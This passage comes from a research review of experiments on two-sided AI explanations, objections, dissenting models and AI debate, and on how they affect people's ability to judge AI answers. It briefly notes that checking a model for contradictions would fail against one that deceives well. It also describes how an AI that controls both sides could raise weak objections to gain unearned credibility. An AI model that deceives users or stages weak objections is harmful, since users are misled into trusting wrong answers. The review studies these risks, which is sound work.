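People who had read the arguments deferred less to the model, moving less towards its guess during the conversation. They were also more likely to reach the right answer when the guess was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues saw no corresponding drop in accuracy when it was right.

Recchia and colleagues plot each group's accuracy on right and wrong guesses without printing the numbers, but they can be roughly estimated from other numbers in the paper. Each person faced one wrong guess, and 72 of the 192 overcame it. With 96 people in each group, a difference around that average would have to be about 23 points to reach p < 0.001, for example 49% with the arguments and 26% without. To match the overall accuracy figures, people would then have been right about 81% of the time with the arguments and 83% without when the guess was right. This gives a d' of about 0.85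 with the arguments and 0.3 without, a larger gain from the second side than in either of the other experiments.

That estimate deserves little weight. The comparison behind it was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it before they saw the data. They had planned another test, which used the probabilities people gave and came closer to measuring discrimination. In that test, the arguments had no significant effect on the gap between how far people moved towards right guesses and how far they moved towards wrong ones (p = 0.48).

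It is also unclear how often people caught an error. In 20 of the 72 conversations in which someone overcame a wrong guess, the model had switched to supporting the right answer, so those participants may only have accepted its new answer. The arguments might have prompted people to ask questions that led the model to switch, but that benefit would depend on the conversation rather than on the explanation.

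People who read the arguments gave less accurate probabilities than people who did not. Recchia and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome (lower is better). The average was 0.376 with the arguments and 0.329 without. They attribute the difference to greater confidence in the model among people who did not read the arguments, which improved their scores because the model was right on three questions out of four. Reading both sides therefore made people less confident in many correct answers, though they seldom rejected them.

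### How people weighed the two sides

Si and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions. With two-sided explanations, 41.8% of the reasons were about which paragraph was more convincing, which is the comparison the format should prompt. One person thought a supporting paragraph seemed to be "trying too hard to make the claim true".

Often, though, it was not clear which paragraph was better. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former manager of the New York Yankees, ranks third in baseball history for games won as a manager. ChatGPT gave his rank as third in its supporting paragraph and fifth in its refuting paragraph, and attributed both to Wikipedia. The two statements were equally confident, so a reader would have had to check Wikipedia to know which was right.

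In another 26.9% of the reasons, people said that both paragraphs supported the same answer. ChatGPT sometimes failed to argue for the side it was given. When asked to refute the true claim about Neptune, it wrote that the planet has 14 known moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13 moons". When asked to support the false claim that the only verified original sled from *Citizen Kane* had sold for more than $100,000, it acknowledged that there was more than one sled. People noticed these failures and took them as a sign of which answer was right.

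Contradictions also helped participants in Recchia and colleagues' study. In 40 of the 72 conversations where people overcame a wrong guess, they got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving people.

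This makes the older results hard to apply to current systems. Much of what people learned from GPT-3.5's two-sided explanations came from its failure to argue coherently for false statements. A model that can argue well for either side gives users fewer clues about which side is right. But a better model may also find the real flaw in a wrong answer more often, which would make its objections more useful. Of the three experiments, only the one by Palod and colleagues used newer models, and it is too small to show which effect is stronger.

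Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes for 83% of the one-sided explanations, 72% of the two-sided ones and 57% of the reasoning traces. These ratings are a poor guide to which format improves judgement, since the one-sided explanations had the lowest d' of the three.

Within each format, the ratings show something more interesting. When people found a two-sided explanation helpful, they judged 64% of the answers correctly, compared with 51% when they didn't. With reasoning traces it was the other way round: they were right 56% of the time when they found the trace helpful and 67% of the time when they didn't. People accepted only 36% of the answers whose traces they found unhelpful, and most of those answers were in fact wrong. R1 wrote its traces while it was working on the problems, so a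 trace that is hard to follow may be a sign that the model was struggling. V3 wrote its reasons for and against after the fact, in the same tidy format for every answer, and that format removes any such sign. (People chose these ratings themselves, after seeing the explanations, so the differences may also reflect which problems they understood.)

### Seeing the answer first

The three experiments differ in when participants learned the AI's answer. Si and colleagues' two-sided group never learned it, and Palod and colleagues' participants learned it along with the explanation. Recchia and colleagues' participants committed to their own answer, read the arguments if their group received them, and could then ask for the AI's answer.

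Showing the answer first could matter a great deal if people interpret whatever they read next in light of it. In Recchia and colleagues' second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions on similar topics. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Afterwards they were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a group paid $15 for each correct answer. Another ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answers were right 73% of the time, about the same as those who had seen them (73% to 74%), but ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

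Berger and colleagues take the idea further by having a person and an AI judge each case separately, with a second person deciding when they disagree. They report that this is generally more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Two-sided explanations are appealing partly because they might give someone working alone some of the same independence, but they can hardly do so if that person sees the AI's answer first.

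None of the three experiments varied when or whether people saw the AI's answer while keeping the explanation the same. A better test would give some people both sides with the AI's answer and others the same text without it, and would include one-sided explanations of equal length. If seeing the answer changed only how often people agreed with the AI, and not how well they distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones, a designer could get much of the reduction in overreliance by showing the answer later, without asking anyone to read objections to it.

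## Does it matter who argues the other side and whether objections are rebutted?

Some two-sided explanations include the AI's verdict, while others leave readers to reach their own. Only some rebut the objections they raise. Those objections may come from the system that gave the answer or from another system that disagrees with it. Most experiments change more than one of these features at once, so a good result seldom shows which feature was responsible.

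### Leaving out the verdict

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-driven decision support* (Miller, 2023) argues that for many important decisions an AI system shouldn't recommend an answer. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always says which decision is right, even when unsure, and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they would prefer Bluster.

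Most AI tools resemble Bluster. Even an explanation that discusses several options usually gives evidence for the recommended one and against the rest. Miller proposes evaluative AI instead, in which the system gives evidence for and against each option and the person decides. Without a recommendation, people should be less likely to fixate on one possibility and look only for evidence that supports it. Miller intends this for medium- and high-stakes decisions where a person is accountable and has time to explore the options.

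*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that evaluative AI, the approach Prudence represents, takes more mental effort and that decision makers may prefer a simple recommendation.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea on 302 people, who judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high sale price. An AI model had predicted six of the prices correctly. Everyone saw six features of each house, such as its age and location. The explanations were charts of how strongly each feature counted for or against a price band, using a measure called the weight of evidence:

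weight of evidence = log [P(feature, if the house is in this band) / P(feature, if it is in another band)]

If 60% of low-priced houses are old but only 20% of other houses are, being old has a weight of log 3, or about 1.1, in favour of a low price. A negative weight counts against a price band. When the three price bands are equally common, the AI predicts the one with the highest total weight.

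One group saw the AI's prediction and the chart for the price band it predicted. A second group saw the same chart without the prediction, and a third saw the charts for all three bands, also without the prediction. The table gives the shares of right predictions (H) and wrong predictions (F) that matched people's own answers, with d' and c calculated from them.

| What people saw | H | F | d' | c |
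|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its chart | 82.2% | 73.9% | 0.28 | −0.78 |
| Same chart, no prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | 0.12 | −0.16 |
| Charts for all three bands, no prediction | 75.6% | 53.3% | 0.61 | −0.39 |

The first two rows compare the same explanation with and without the AI's answer, which the experiments by Si, Palod and Recchia did not do. Hiding the answer made people agree with the AI much less often but didn't help them tell right predictions from wrong ones. Many people in the second group ignored the chart, probably because they couldn't tell which price band it was about.

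Adding the charts for the other bands did help. People in the third group had a d' about twice as high as those who saw a recommendation. If every judgement counts as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about 0.1 to 0.5. They also took no longer, at about 18 minutes for the whole task. This is better evidence of improved discrimination than any of the written pro-and-con explanations has produced, although everyone judged the same 12 houses. (Le and colleagues describe F as agreement with wrong predictions, but their formula counts any wrong answer on those houses. With three price bands, the two can differ.)

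The charts had an advantage over written arguments because each bar came from the model's own calculation, so people could see when two price bands were almost equally likely. A chatbot that writes one paragraph for an answer and one against it can make both sound equally strong, whatever the evidence. But the charts didn't help when the model's evidence was misleading. For one house, every feature favoured a medium price, so everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high.

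### Adding objections to a verdict

Many products will keep giving verdicts because users want answers. In a fact-checking experiment, Warren and colleagues tested uncertainty explanations, which kept the AI's verdict and added reasons to doubt it but did not rebut those reasons. People who saw these explanations were practically no better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones.

One of the explanations suggests why the doubts didn't help more. The AI judged, with 31% certainty, that it was false that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. Its explanation first cited a headline saying that a professor had *not* said this about windmills. It then took the words "never generate" out of context from the same headline and listed them as a reason to think the claim might be true. One participant said that the AI was sometimes "very contradictory and confused".

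*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had more success by showing objections only when users trusted the AI a great deal. In its experiments, lay people answered 30 science questions and doctors made 30 diagnoses. For each problem, participants chose an answer, saw the AI's prediction and confidence, and made a final choice. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Whenever the latest rating was above 8, the AI added one or two reasons why its next prediction might be wrong. For example, it might diagnose bronchitis but mention another possible diagnosis without ruling it out.

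Srinivasan and Thomason looked at cases where a highly trusting user had first chosen a different answer from the AI's. Across three settings, the objections cut overreliance by 10% to 23%. They cut total inappropriate reliance by 19% to 36%. This total adds the share of wrong predictions that users switched to and the share of right predictions that they refused. (The paper's headline figure of 38% comes from users with *low* trust, who saw reasons in favour of the AI's prediction.)

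These figures suggest that users did more than become cautious. In at least one setting, the total fell by more than the drop in overreliance can explain, so users there must also have rejected fewer correct predictions, whereas greater caution would have made them reject more.

Showing objections with every answer helped less than showing them only some of the time. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users who always saw objections did worse than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people stop reading objections closely when every answer includes them.

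The content of the objections may not explain all of the improvement. In another experiment with the science questions, highly trusting users saw no objections but had to wait 10 seconds before making a final choice. Their inappropriate reliance still fell and their accuracy rose. The groups were also small, with 30 people for each version of the science questions and 20 doctors for each version of the diagnoses. Because objections can lower trust, the people who still gave ratings of 9 or 10 may have differed between versions.

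### A second model that disagrees

An objection may influence users more if it comes from a different source. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) asked 178 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. Everyone saw the same 20 reviews and one model's predictions for them, eight of which were wrong. The explanations were highlighted words, as chatbot explanations were not yet common in such experiments.

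One group saw only the predictions. A second group also saw words that supported each prediction, and a third saw words for and against it, all chosen by the same model. The fourth group saw the supporting words, followed by a note that another model predicted the opposite and the words that supported that opposite prediction.

People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly fewer wrong predictions than people who saw only supporting words (p < 0.001) or people who saw both sides from one model (p = 0.009). They also trusted the AI least of the four groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups.

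Reingold and colleagues argue that accuracy would have dropped if people had merely agreed with the model less often, but the drop could have been too small to notice. For example, people who accept 80% of right predictions and 70% of wrong ones might become warier, with no change in d', and accept 70% and 58% instead. With 12 right predictions and 8 wrong ones, their accuracy would fall only from 60% to 58.7%. An experiment with about 45 people per group could hardly detect that, so the dissent may only have shifted response bias.

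It is also unclear whether the difference came from using a second model. One group saw conflicting verdicts from two models, while another saw one model's verdict with evidence for both sides. A single system that output "genuine, but possibly fake" might have had the same effect as the two models.

The experiment also did not test whether people could use disagreement between the models to decide which predictions to check, which may be the most useful feature of a second model. In ordinary use, the two models disagreed on only 10% of reviews, and the first model was wrong on at least a quarter of these, compared with 13% of reviews overall. Reingold and colleagues used only reviews on which the models disagreed, so every prediction came with a dissent, and its presence could not help people pick out the predictions more likely to be wrong.

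Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, plans an experiment that isolates the effect of using two AI systems instead of one. Some doctors and medical students would see one system present two possible diagnoses, each with a justification. Others would see two systems, each defending one diagnosis. Fregosi expects participants to treat disagreement between two systems like disagreement between two experts, but to suspect that a single system that contradicts itself is incoherent. At least 50 participants would each see five such cases, so only a large difference would be easy to detect.

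### Debate and consultancy

In the formats discussed so far, nobody answers the objections. A debate lets the opposing sides answer each other, and the judge gets no verdict from the AI.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy on 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. The 68 participants first judged a claim true or false. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o then argued for opposite answers over three rounds, citing sources, and the participant could question either of them. In consultancy, one copy argued for a single answer, which was right about half the time, and the participant could question it too. Participants then gave a final judgement.

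Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate, while with consultancy it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each figure comes from 448 sessions. After a debate, people's confidence was also a better guide to whether they were right, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy (lower is better).

Consultants persuaded many people, even though average accuracy hardly changed. Rahman and colleagues report results separately for right and wrong consultants, so d' and c can be calculated. The share of people who held the consultant's answer rose from 62% to 84% when that answer was right, and from 39% to 63% when it was wrong. The value of d' rose only from 0.58 to 0.67, which means people became scarcely better at telling when the consultant was right. But c fell from about 0 to −0.66, which means they became much readier to agree with the consultant.

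With debate, d' rose from about 0.67 to 1.05, assuming people were equally ready to call a claim true or false. The second debater helped mainly by keeping misleading arguments from changing the minds of people who started with the right answer. Depending on how confident they were, 27% to 41% of these people switched to the wrong answer after a consultancy, compared with 12% to 20% after a debate. People who started with the wrong answer corrected themselves at similar rates in both.

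An opponent can do this by mentioning what the other side leaves out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites earlier consultancies with human experts, in which many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. In the desert example, a debater arguing against the Sahara has a strong reason to mention Antarctica. This protection is limited when both debaters are copies of the same model, as they were here, because if one copy can't produce an objection, the other probably can't either.

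### How often the consultant is wrong

Comparing debate with consultancy makes debate look better in one respect, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that ordinary use of an AI system has the same structure as consultancy, since a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, but a good chatbot is wrong less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which uses weak AI models as judges, doesn't force the consultant to argue for false answers in its baseline, because doing so makes the baseline weaker.

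The figures from Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. Suppose their participants had responded in the same way to right and wrong consultants, but the consultant had been right 90% of the time. They would then have judged about 79% of claims correctly, which is better than the 70% they achieved after debates. The two procedures would break even with a consultant that was right about 70% of the time. (Someone who always agreed with the 90% consultant would do better still.)

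Debate improved people's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones more than consultancy did. This advantage doesn't depend on how often the consultant is right, but debate's advantage in overall accuracy does. If an AI is usually right, withholding its answer and presenting both sides equally deprives users of the most useful information it could give them. Debate makes more sense where there is no good reason to trust the AI's first answer.

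### A larger experiment with unfamiliar topics

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total. The claims were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-4o. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Each participant saw only one debate or consultancy.

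Accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With consultancy, the change from 51.3% to 48.8% was not significant.

The 16-point rise after debate agrees with the result of Rahman and colleagues but supports it less than the size of the rise suggests, because the debate group started well below the 50% that people would get by guessing. Both groups had about the same mix of people with correct and mistaken general beliefs about the topic, so the ten-point gap between them before the AI had said anything was probably due to chance, and some of it would tend to disappear when people answered again. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. At those sizes, the debate group's final 57.6% is not significantly higher than either 50% or the consultancy group's 48.8%.

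Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learn something from a debate that helps them answer a related question. One debate was about whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Afterwards, people answered a question about whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone who had concluded from the debate that supersonic aircraft carried passengers should have found this easier.

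Accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question after it. The second figure was not significantly better than chance (95% interval 49% to 67%; p = 1.0 after correction for multiple tests). Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit of debate carries over to related questions, partly because final accuracy was almost the same as on the debated question itself. But the interval for that difference runs from about −15 to 13 points, so the experiment could have missed a large drop in accuracy. It also can't show whether people learned about the topic or only which answer to choose.

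When several people judged the same kind of debate, a simple majority vote raised accuracy to 62.5%, from an average of 43.1% for individual judges. Letting people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

Replacing the human judges with AI models would save people the reading, but the results were mixed. Adding the debate arguments raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that change was not quite significant, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. In an earlier test, Rahman and colleagues found that AI judges were 69.8% accurate after debates, about the same as their human judges, and 78.5% accurate when they took on the backgrounds and beliefs of particular people.

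### When the debate comes with a verdict

A company could have AI systems debate a claim and judge the debate, then tell users which side won. *Beyond Detection* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a fact-checking system, ED2D, that works this way. One team of AI agents argues that a claim is true and another argues that it is false, using evidence from sources such as Wikipedia. A panel of AI judges then scores the debate and reaches a verdict. Han and colleagues tested ED2D on 448 claims already checked by the fact-checking website Snopes, and its verdict was right for 78% of them.

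They then showed claims to 200 people. Some saw only the claim, while others also saw ED2D's output, a Snopes article or both. ED2D's output included the verdict, the full transcript of the debate and the evidence, so people could read both sides and every rebuttal. Half of the people saw claims that ED2D had judged correctly, and the other half saw claims that it had got wrong.

Without help, people judged about 65% of claims correctly, whether or not ED2D had been right about them. With ED2D's output, they judged 81% correctly when it was right and 47% when it was wrong. In the next table, agreement with ED2D's verdict counts as acceptance, even for people who never saw the verdict. The table also gives the corresponding figures for consultancy in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues.

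| | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 61.9% | 39.1% | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| After consultancy | 83.9% | 62.6% | 0.67 | −0.66 |
| Claim only | 65.5% | 35.8% | 0.76 | −0.02 |
| Claim with ED2D's verdict and debate | 80.8% | 53.0% | 0.80 | −0.47 |

The two pairs of rows are very similar. ED2D's users could read a complete debate, but it affected them much as a single consultant affected participants in the other experiment. They became more likely to agree with ED2D but hardly better at telling when it was right. Because ED2D is usually right, this still raised their accuracy to about 73% at its actual error rate, compared with 65% for people who saw only the claim. Accepting every verdict would have given 78%.

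When ED2D was wrong, it also made correct human fact-checks less effective. Readers judged 82% of these claims correctly after reading only the Snopes article, but 72% when they also saw ED2D's output, so the AI undid more than half of the article's benefit. When ED2D was right, adding its output to the article raised accuracy only from 87% to 90%. Weighted by how often ED2D is right and wrong, the gains and losses almost exactly cancel, so someone who already has a good fact-check would gain practically nothing from ED2D.

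The verdict may be to blame, since debates without one improved discrimination, but no group saw the transcript without the verdict, and each group had only 25 people. Another possible explanation is that ED2D's users couldn't question the debaters, while participants in the COVID-19 debates could. Han and colleagues could separate these explanations by giving some people the same transcripts without the verdict.

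### Does an AI gain credibility by answering its own objections?

The formats differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of rebuttals. The last column compares each format with the control or alternative in its own experiment.

| Format | Verdict shown | Objections answered | Who objects | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charts for every price band | No | No | Same system | Higher |
| Uncertainty explanations | Yes | No | Same system | No clear change |
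| Objections at high trust | Yes | No | Same system | Probably higher |
| Dissent on hotel reviews | Two, in conflict | No | Second model | Unclear |
| Debate on COVID-19 claims | No | Yes | Second copy | Higher |
| Debate on unfamiliar topics | No | Yes | Second copy | Unclear |
| ED2D | Yes | Yes | Opposing agents | Hardly changed |

No two of these formats differ only in whether somebody answers the objections. The two-sided explanations that Si and Palod tested both left the objections unanswered. No published experiment appears to directly compare AI explanations that rebut objections with ones that don't.

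The closest test is by Ou, Ho and Wijaya (2025), in *Harnessing AI to Address Misinformation on Cultivated Meat*. They varied whether a chatbot's correction was one-sided or two-sided and whether the chatbot appeared to have high or low expertise. People found two-sided corrections more credible when the chatbot seemed more expert. This is a concern because a chatbot can easily be made to seem expert even when its answer is wrong. The experiment didn't isolate the effect of rebuttals.

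For now, we have to rely on research on messages by people. O'Keefe found that, outside advertising, audiences see messages as more credible when they rebut objections. If users respond to AI explanations the same way, an AI that rebuts the objections it raises will seem more credible whether its answer is right or wrong. Users would accept more of its answers (lower c) but would be no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (unchanged d'). This is an inference that no experiment with AI explanations has confirmed.

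The credibility would be unearned because the AI controls both sides of the exchange. It can choose objections it can answer, phrase them weakly and have the last word. For example, an AI that wrongly names the Sahara as the largest desert might raise the objection that the Sahara has some green oases, then correctly explain why these don't matter. This looks like careful scrutiny, but the AI never mentions the serious objection, which is that Antarctica is a larger desert. In a debate, the opponent chooses the objections and can reply to a poor rebuttal.

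The effect may be small. Even in research on people, refutational messages had only a slight advantage on average, and it varied a lot between studies. An AI's rebuttals of sound objections may also tend to be evasive or inconsistent, and readers who notice this could become better at spotting wrong answers. But in the ED2D results, people could read the losing side's arguments and the replies to them, and still accepted more than half of the wrong verdicts.

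An experiment could settle this by giving users AI answers to questions they can't check, with half the answers wrong. One group would read only reasons for each answer, and a second would also read unanswered objections. For a third group, the same AI would rebut those objections, and for a fourth, a second system would have a chance to reply to the rebuttals. The texts should be equally long, and everyone should see the AI's verdict. If the third group accepted more right *and* more wrong answers than the second, with no gain in d' (the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones), the rebuttals would have made the AI more persuasive without helping users spot errors. A higher d' in the fourth group than in the third would be a good reason to use a second system.

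## Do novices, experts and people with firm beliefs respond differently?

Knowledge, the ability to check an answer and prior belief often go together, but they should affect how a reader responds to objections in different ways. Suppose three people ask a chatbot which desert is the largest. The first is a geography teacher, whose knowledge helps in seeing whether an objection is any good. The second knows little geography but has a table of rainfall figures and areas, and so can follow up an objection without being able to judge it on sight. The third has been sure since childhood that the answer is the Sahara. A firm belief like this affects which side the reader hopes is right, and it can be mistaken.

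Research on persuasive messages looked mainly at the audience's education and initial opinion, and neither made much difference in O'Keefe's meta-analysis. Some AI experiments have measured traits that are more likely to matter.

### People who say they know the answer

In Palod and colleagues' experiment with exam problems, participants rated their familiarity with each problem before they saw the AI's answer. The table gives the share of answers they judged correctly. The number of judgements, in brackets, is calculated from the published percentages.

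| Participant's rating | Answer only | Reasons for | Reasons for and against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% (35) | 76.9% (13) | 61.5% (13) |
| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% (97) | 61.0% (105) | 64.0% (89) |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% (60) | 51.2% (82) | 56.7% (90) |

The top row has too few judgements to show that objections confuse people who already know the answer. People who claimed to know accepted about two in five wrong answers, whether they saw both sides (2 of 5) or only the answer (7 of 18). Their responses differed only for right answers. They accepted all 17 when they saw only the answer and 5 of 8 when they saw both sides, so the difference comes from three rejected answers.

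People gave their ratings before they saw the explanations, so the format can't have caused the difference in how many claimed to know. The answer-only group happened to include more of these claims, which raised its overall score. When they are excluded, the advantage of seeing both sides over seeing only the answer grows from 7 percentage points to 13.

The advantage over one-sided explanations is much less certain. In each of the two groups less familiar with the problem, d' was about 0.2 higher with both sides, which could easily be due to chance. People who thought they might solve the problem accepted 33% of wrong answers with both sides and 53% with only reasons for the answer. For people who could not solve it, the figures were 61% and 65%. Perhaps readers need some grasp of a problem before an objection can persuade them. But the people with some grasp also accepted fewer right answers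 when they saw both sides (61% compared with 72%), and much of the change was therefore extra caution.

### When users fill the gaps themselves

Users' prior knowledge can also make a method of checking AI look better than it is. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that people's strategies, such as cross-examining the model, had contributed.

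Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found a pattern that doesn't fit well with this. On factual questions from MMLU, a test covering many academic subjects, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a replication, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. In both datasets, people who had sent more than one message were significantly less likely to be right.

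Recchia and colleagues suggest that some people used a simpler strategy of answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, and a user knows the answers to 40, including 10 that the model gets wrong. With this strategy the user gets 80 right, beating the model through prior knowledge without finding a flaw in anything it wrote. If a better model gets 95 right and misses only one question that the user knows, the same strategy gives 96, so the user contributes less as the model improves.

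The number of messages can't prove that people did this. Hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, even if the questioning helped. The reanalysis also found no such pattern for QuALITY, a reading comprehension test where people with the model had also done better than the model alone. People may have contributed some other skill on that test. But when Recchia and colleagues ran their own experiment, using questions that most participants couldn't answer, people with the model no longer did better than the model alone.

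They also tested whether general reasoning ability made a difference. Participants' accuracy correlated only weakly with their numeracy (0.25) and their ability to judge syllogisms (0.15), and not significantly with their scores on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. Reasoning ability may not help much if participants don't know the relevant fact about contract law.

### Right but unsure

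*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded what 257 medical students believed before they saw an AI's advice. The students were in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each read 15 cases, for a total of 3,855 decisions, and divided 100 percentage points among five possible drugs in each case. They then saw GPT-4o's advice, with or without a one-sided or mostly one-sided explanation, and could divide the points again. They earned more money for putting more points on the right drug. GPT-4o was right in about 73% of cases, and the students had scored 62% on similar questions beforehand.

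Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the percentage of points students put on the right drug. When GPT-4o was right, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, from 87.4% to 93.7%. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, from 14.3% to 9.4%. Overall, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 percentage points because GPT-4o was usually right. They also made students more certain of their final answers, whether GPT-4o was right or wrong.

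The effect depended heavily on the student's first choice. Each cell in this table gives accuracy without an explanation, then with one.

| Student's first choice | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 96.2%, 96.8% | 35.7%, 21.3% |
| Wrong | 74.6%, 88.4% | 4.9%, 3.6% |

Students who initially chose the right drug could gain almost nothing from an explanation and lose a good deal, while the reverse was true for students who initially chose the wrong one.

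Khanna and colleagues then split the students at the median by competence (how often their first choices were right) and by confidence (how heavily they concentrated their points). The next table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy that came with explanations.

| Students | GPT-4o right | GPT-4o wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| More competent, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.3 |
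| More competent, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less competent, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less competent, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations hurt competent but unsure students the most, partly because these students had more to lose. Without explanations, they kept 22.4% of their points on the right drug, more than any other group. With explanations, they kept 10.0%. Khanna and colleagues think these students had good reason to doubt the advice but were not confident enough in their own view to resist a fluent argument against it.

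Their mathematical model doesn't quite support the claim that explanations hurt unsure students most. In the model, an explanation multiplies the weight a student gives to the AI's advice. Suppose it doubles that weight, and GPT-4o recommends a wrong drug. A student who began with 80% on the right drug and 5% on each of the others would end with 54% on the right drug without the explanation and 39% with it. A less certain student, who began with 40% on the right drug and 15% on each of the others, would end with 16% and 10%. The explanation therefore takes 15 percentage points from the surer student and 6 from the less certain one. For unsure students to lose most, explanations would have to sway them more strongly, which is plausible, but the model doesn't predict it.

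The group differences are also uncertain. The analysis was exploratory, and when GPT-4o was wrong, the effect of explanations did not differ significantly with students' competence or confidence. The clearest difference was that explanations helped confident students more than others when GPT-4o was right.

Khanna and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving explanations only to less competent doctors, although on their figures it would be better to give them to everyone. They estimate that restricting explanations in this way would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for giving them to everyone. But the 4.7 is the gain among those who would get explanations, who are only half the sample, so the gain averaged over everyone would be about 2.3 points.

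One version of the advice came fairly close to a two-sided explanation. Half of the students saw GPT-4o's two most likely drugs with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%, and if they also got an explanation, it discussed both drugs. Among students who got explanations, those who saw two drugs were more accurate than those who saw one when GPT-4o's first choice was wrong (11.6% vs. 7.3%) but less accurate when it was right (91.7% vs. 95.6%). Students who spread their points over two drugs would produce this pattern even if they were no better at telling good advice from bad.

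### Firm beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people to find 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 with sceptical ones for their experiment on debate and consultancy. These beliefs poorly predicted how accurately people judged particular claims. Before hearing from the AI, the mainstream group judged about 64% of claims correctly and the sceptical group about 61%. Someone who rightly believes that masks work may still be wrong about how homemade cloth masks compare with surgical ones.

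Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. Consultancy, which uses a single adviser, lowered the mainstream group's accuracy from 63% to 56% and raised the sceptical group's from 59% to 64%. Debate's lead over consultancy was larger in the mainstream group (15 points) than in the sceptical group (5 points) only because the groups responded differently to consultancy. That difference may be due to chance, since a test of whether belief changed the effect of the format was not significant (p = 0.13).

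The next table shows how often people ended up with the right answer after a consultancy, depending on whether the consultant argued for the answer they already held.

| Consultant's position | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed, and both were right | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Agreed, and both were wrong | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Disagreed, and the consultant was right | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Disagreed, and the consultant was wrong | 39.5% | 60.9% |

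Across both groups, 75% of people changed their answer when a consultant correctly disagreed with them, and 51% did when a consultant wrongly disagreed. These figures seem to contradict Rahman and colleagues' claim that disagreement often made people resist. The mainstream group was easier to mislead, giving up a right answer about 60% of the time, compared with 39% for the sceptical group. People who distrust official advice may also be warier of a confident AI, although the experiment didn't test this.

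When the consultant shared a person's mistake, the person kept the wrong answer 81% of the time. Neither had a reason to argue against it. In the mainstream group, people who began with a wrong answer corrected it about 43% of the time after a debate, 9% after a consultant who agreed with them, and 78% after one who correctly disagreed. A second side therefore helps most when the AI and the user would otherwise make the same mistake, but it can make correction less likely when the AI is right and the user is wrong.

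Debate also seems to protect the kind of person who lost most in the medical experiment. Among people who began with the right answer but had little confidence in it, 12% switched to a wrong answer after a debate, compared with 41% after a consultancy. Debate's advantage in preventing such switches was largest in this group. These figures come from only 17 debates and 27 consultancies, but the difference was significant (p < 0.01).

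### Practising experts

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) summarises earlier research in which experts tended to discount even good AI advice, while novices followed even bad advice. If objections mainly make people more cautious, they should make novices less likely to follow bad advice but experts more likely to discount good advice. However, in *Do as AI say*, an earlier study of diagnostic advice, doctors at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, although those with less expertise in the task were more inclined to agree with it.

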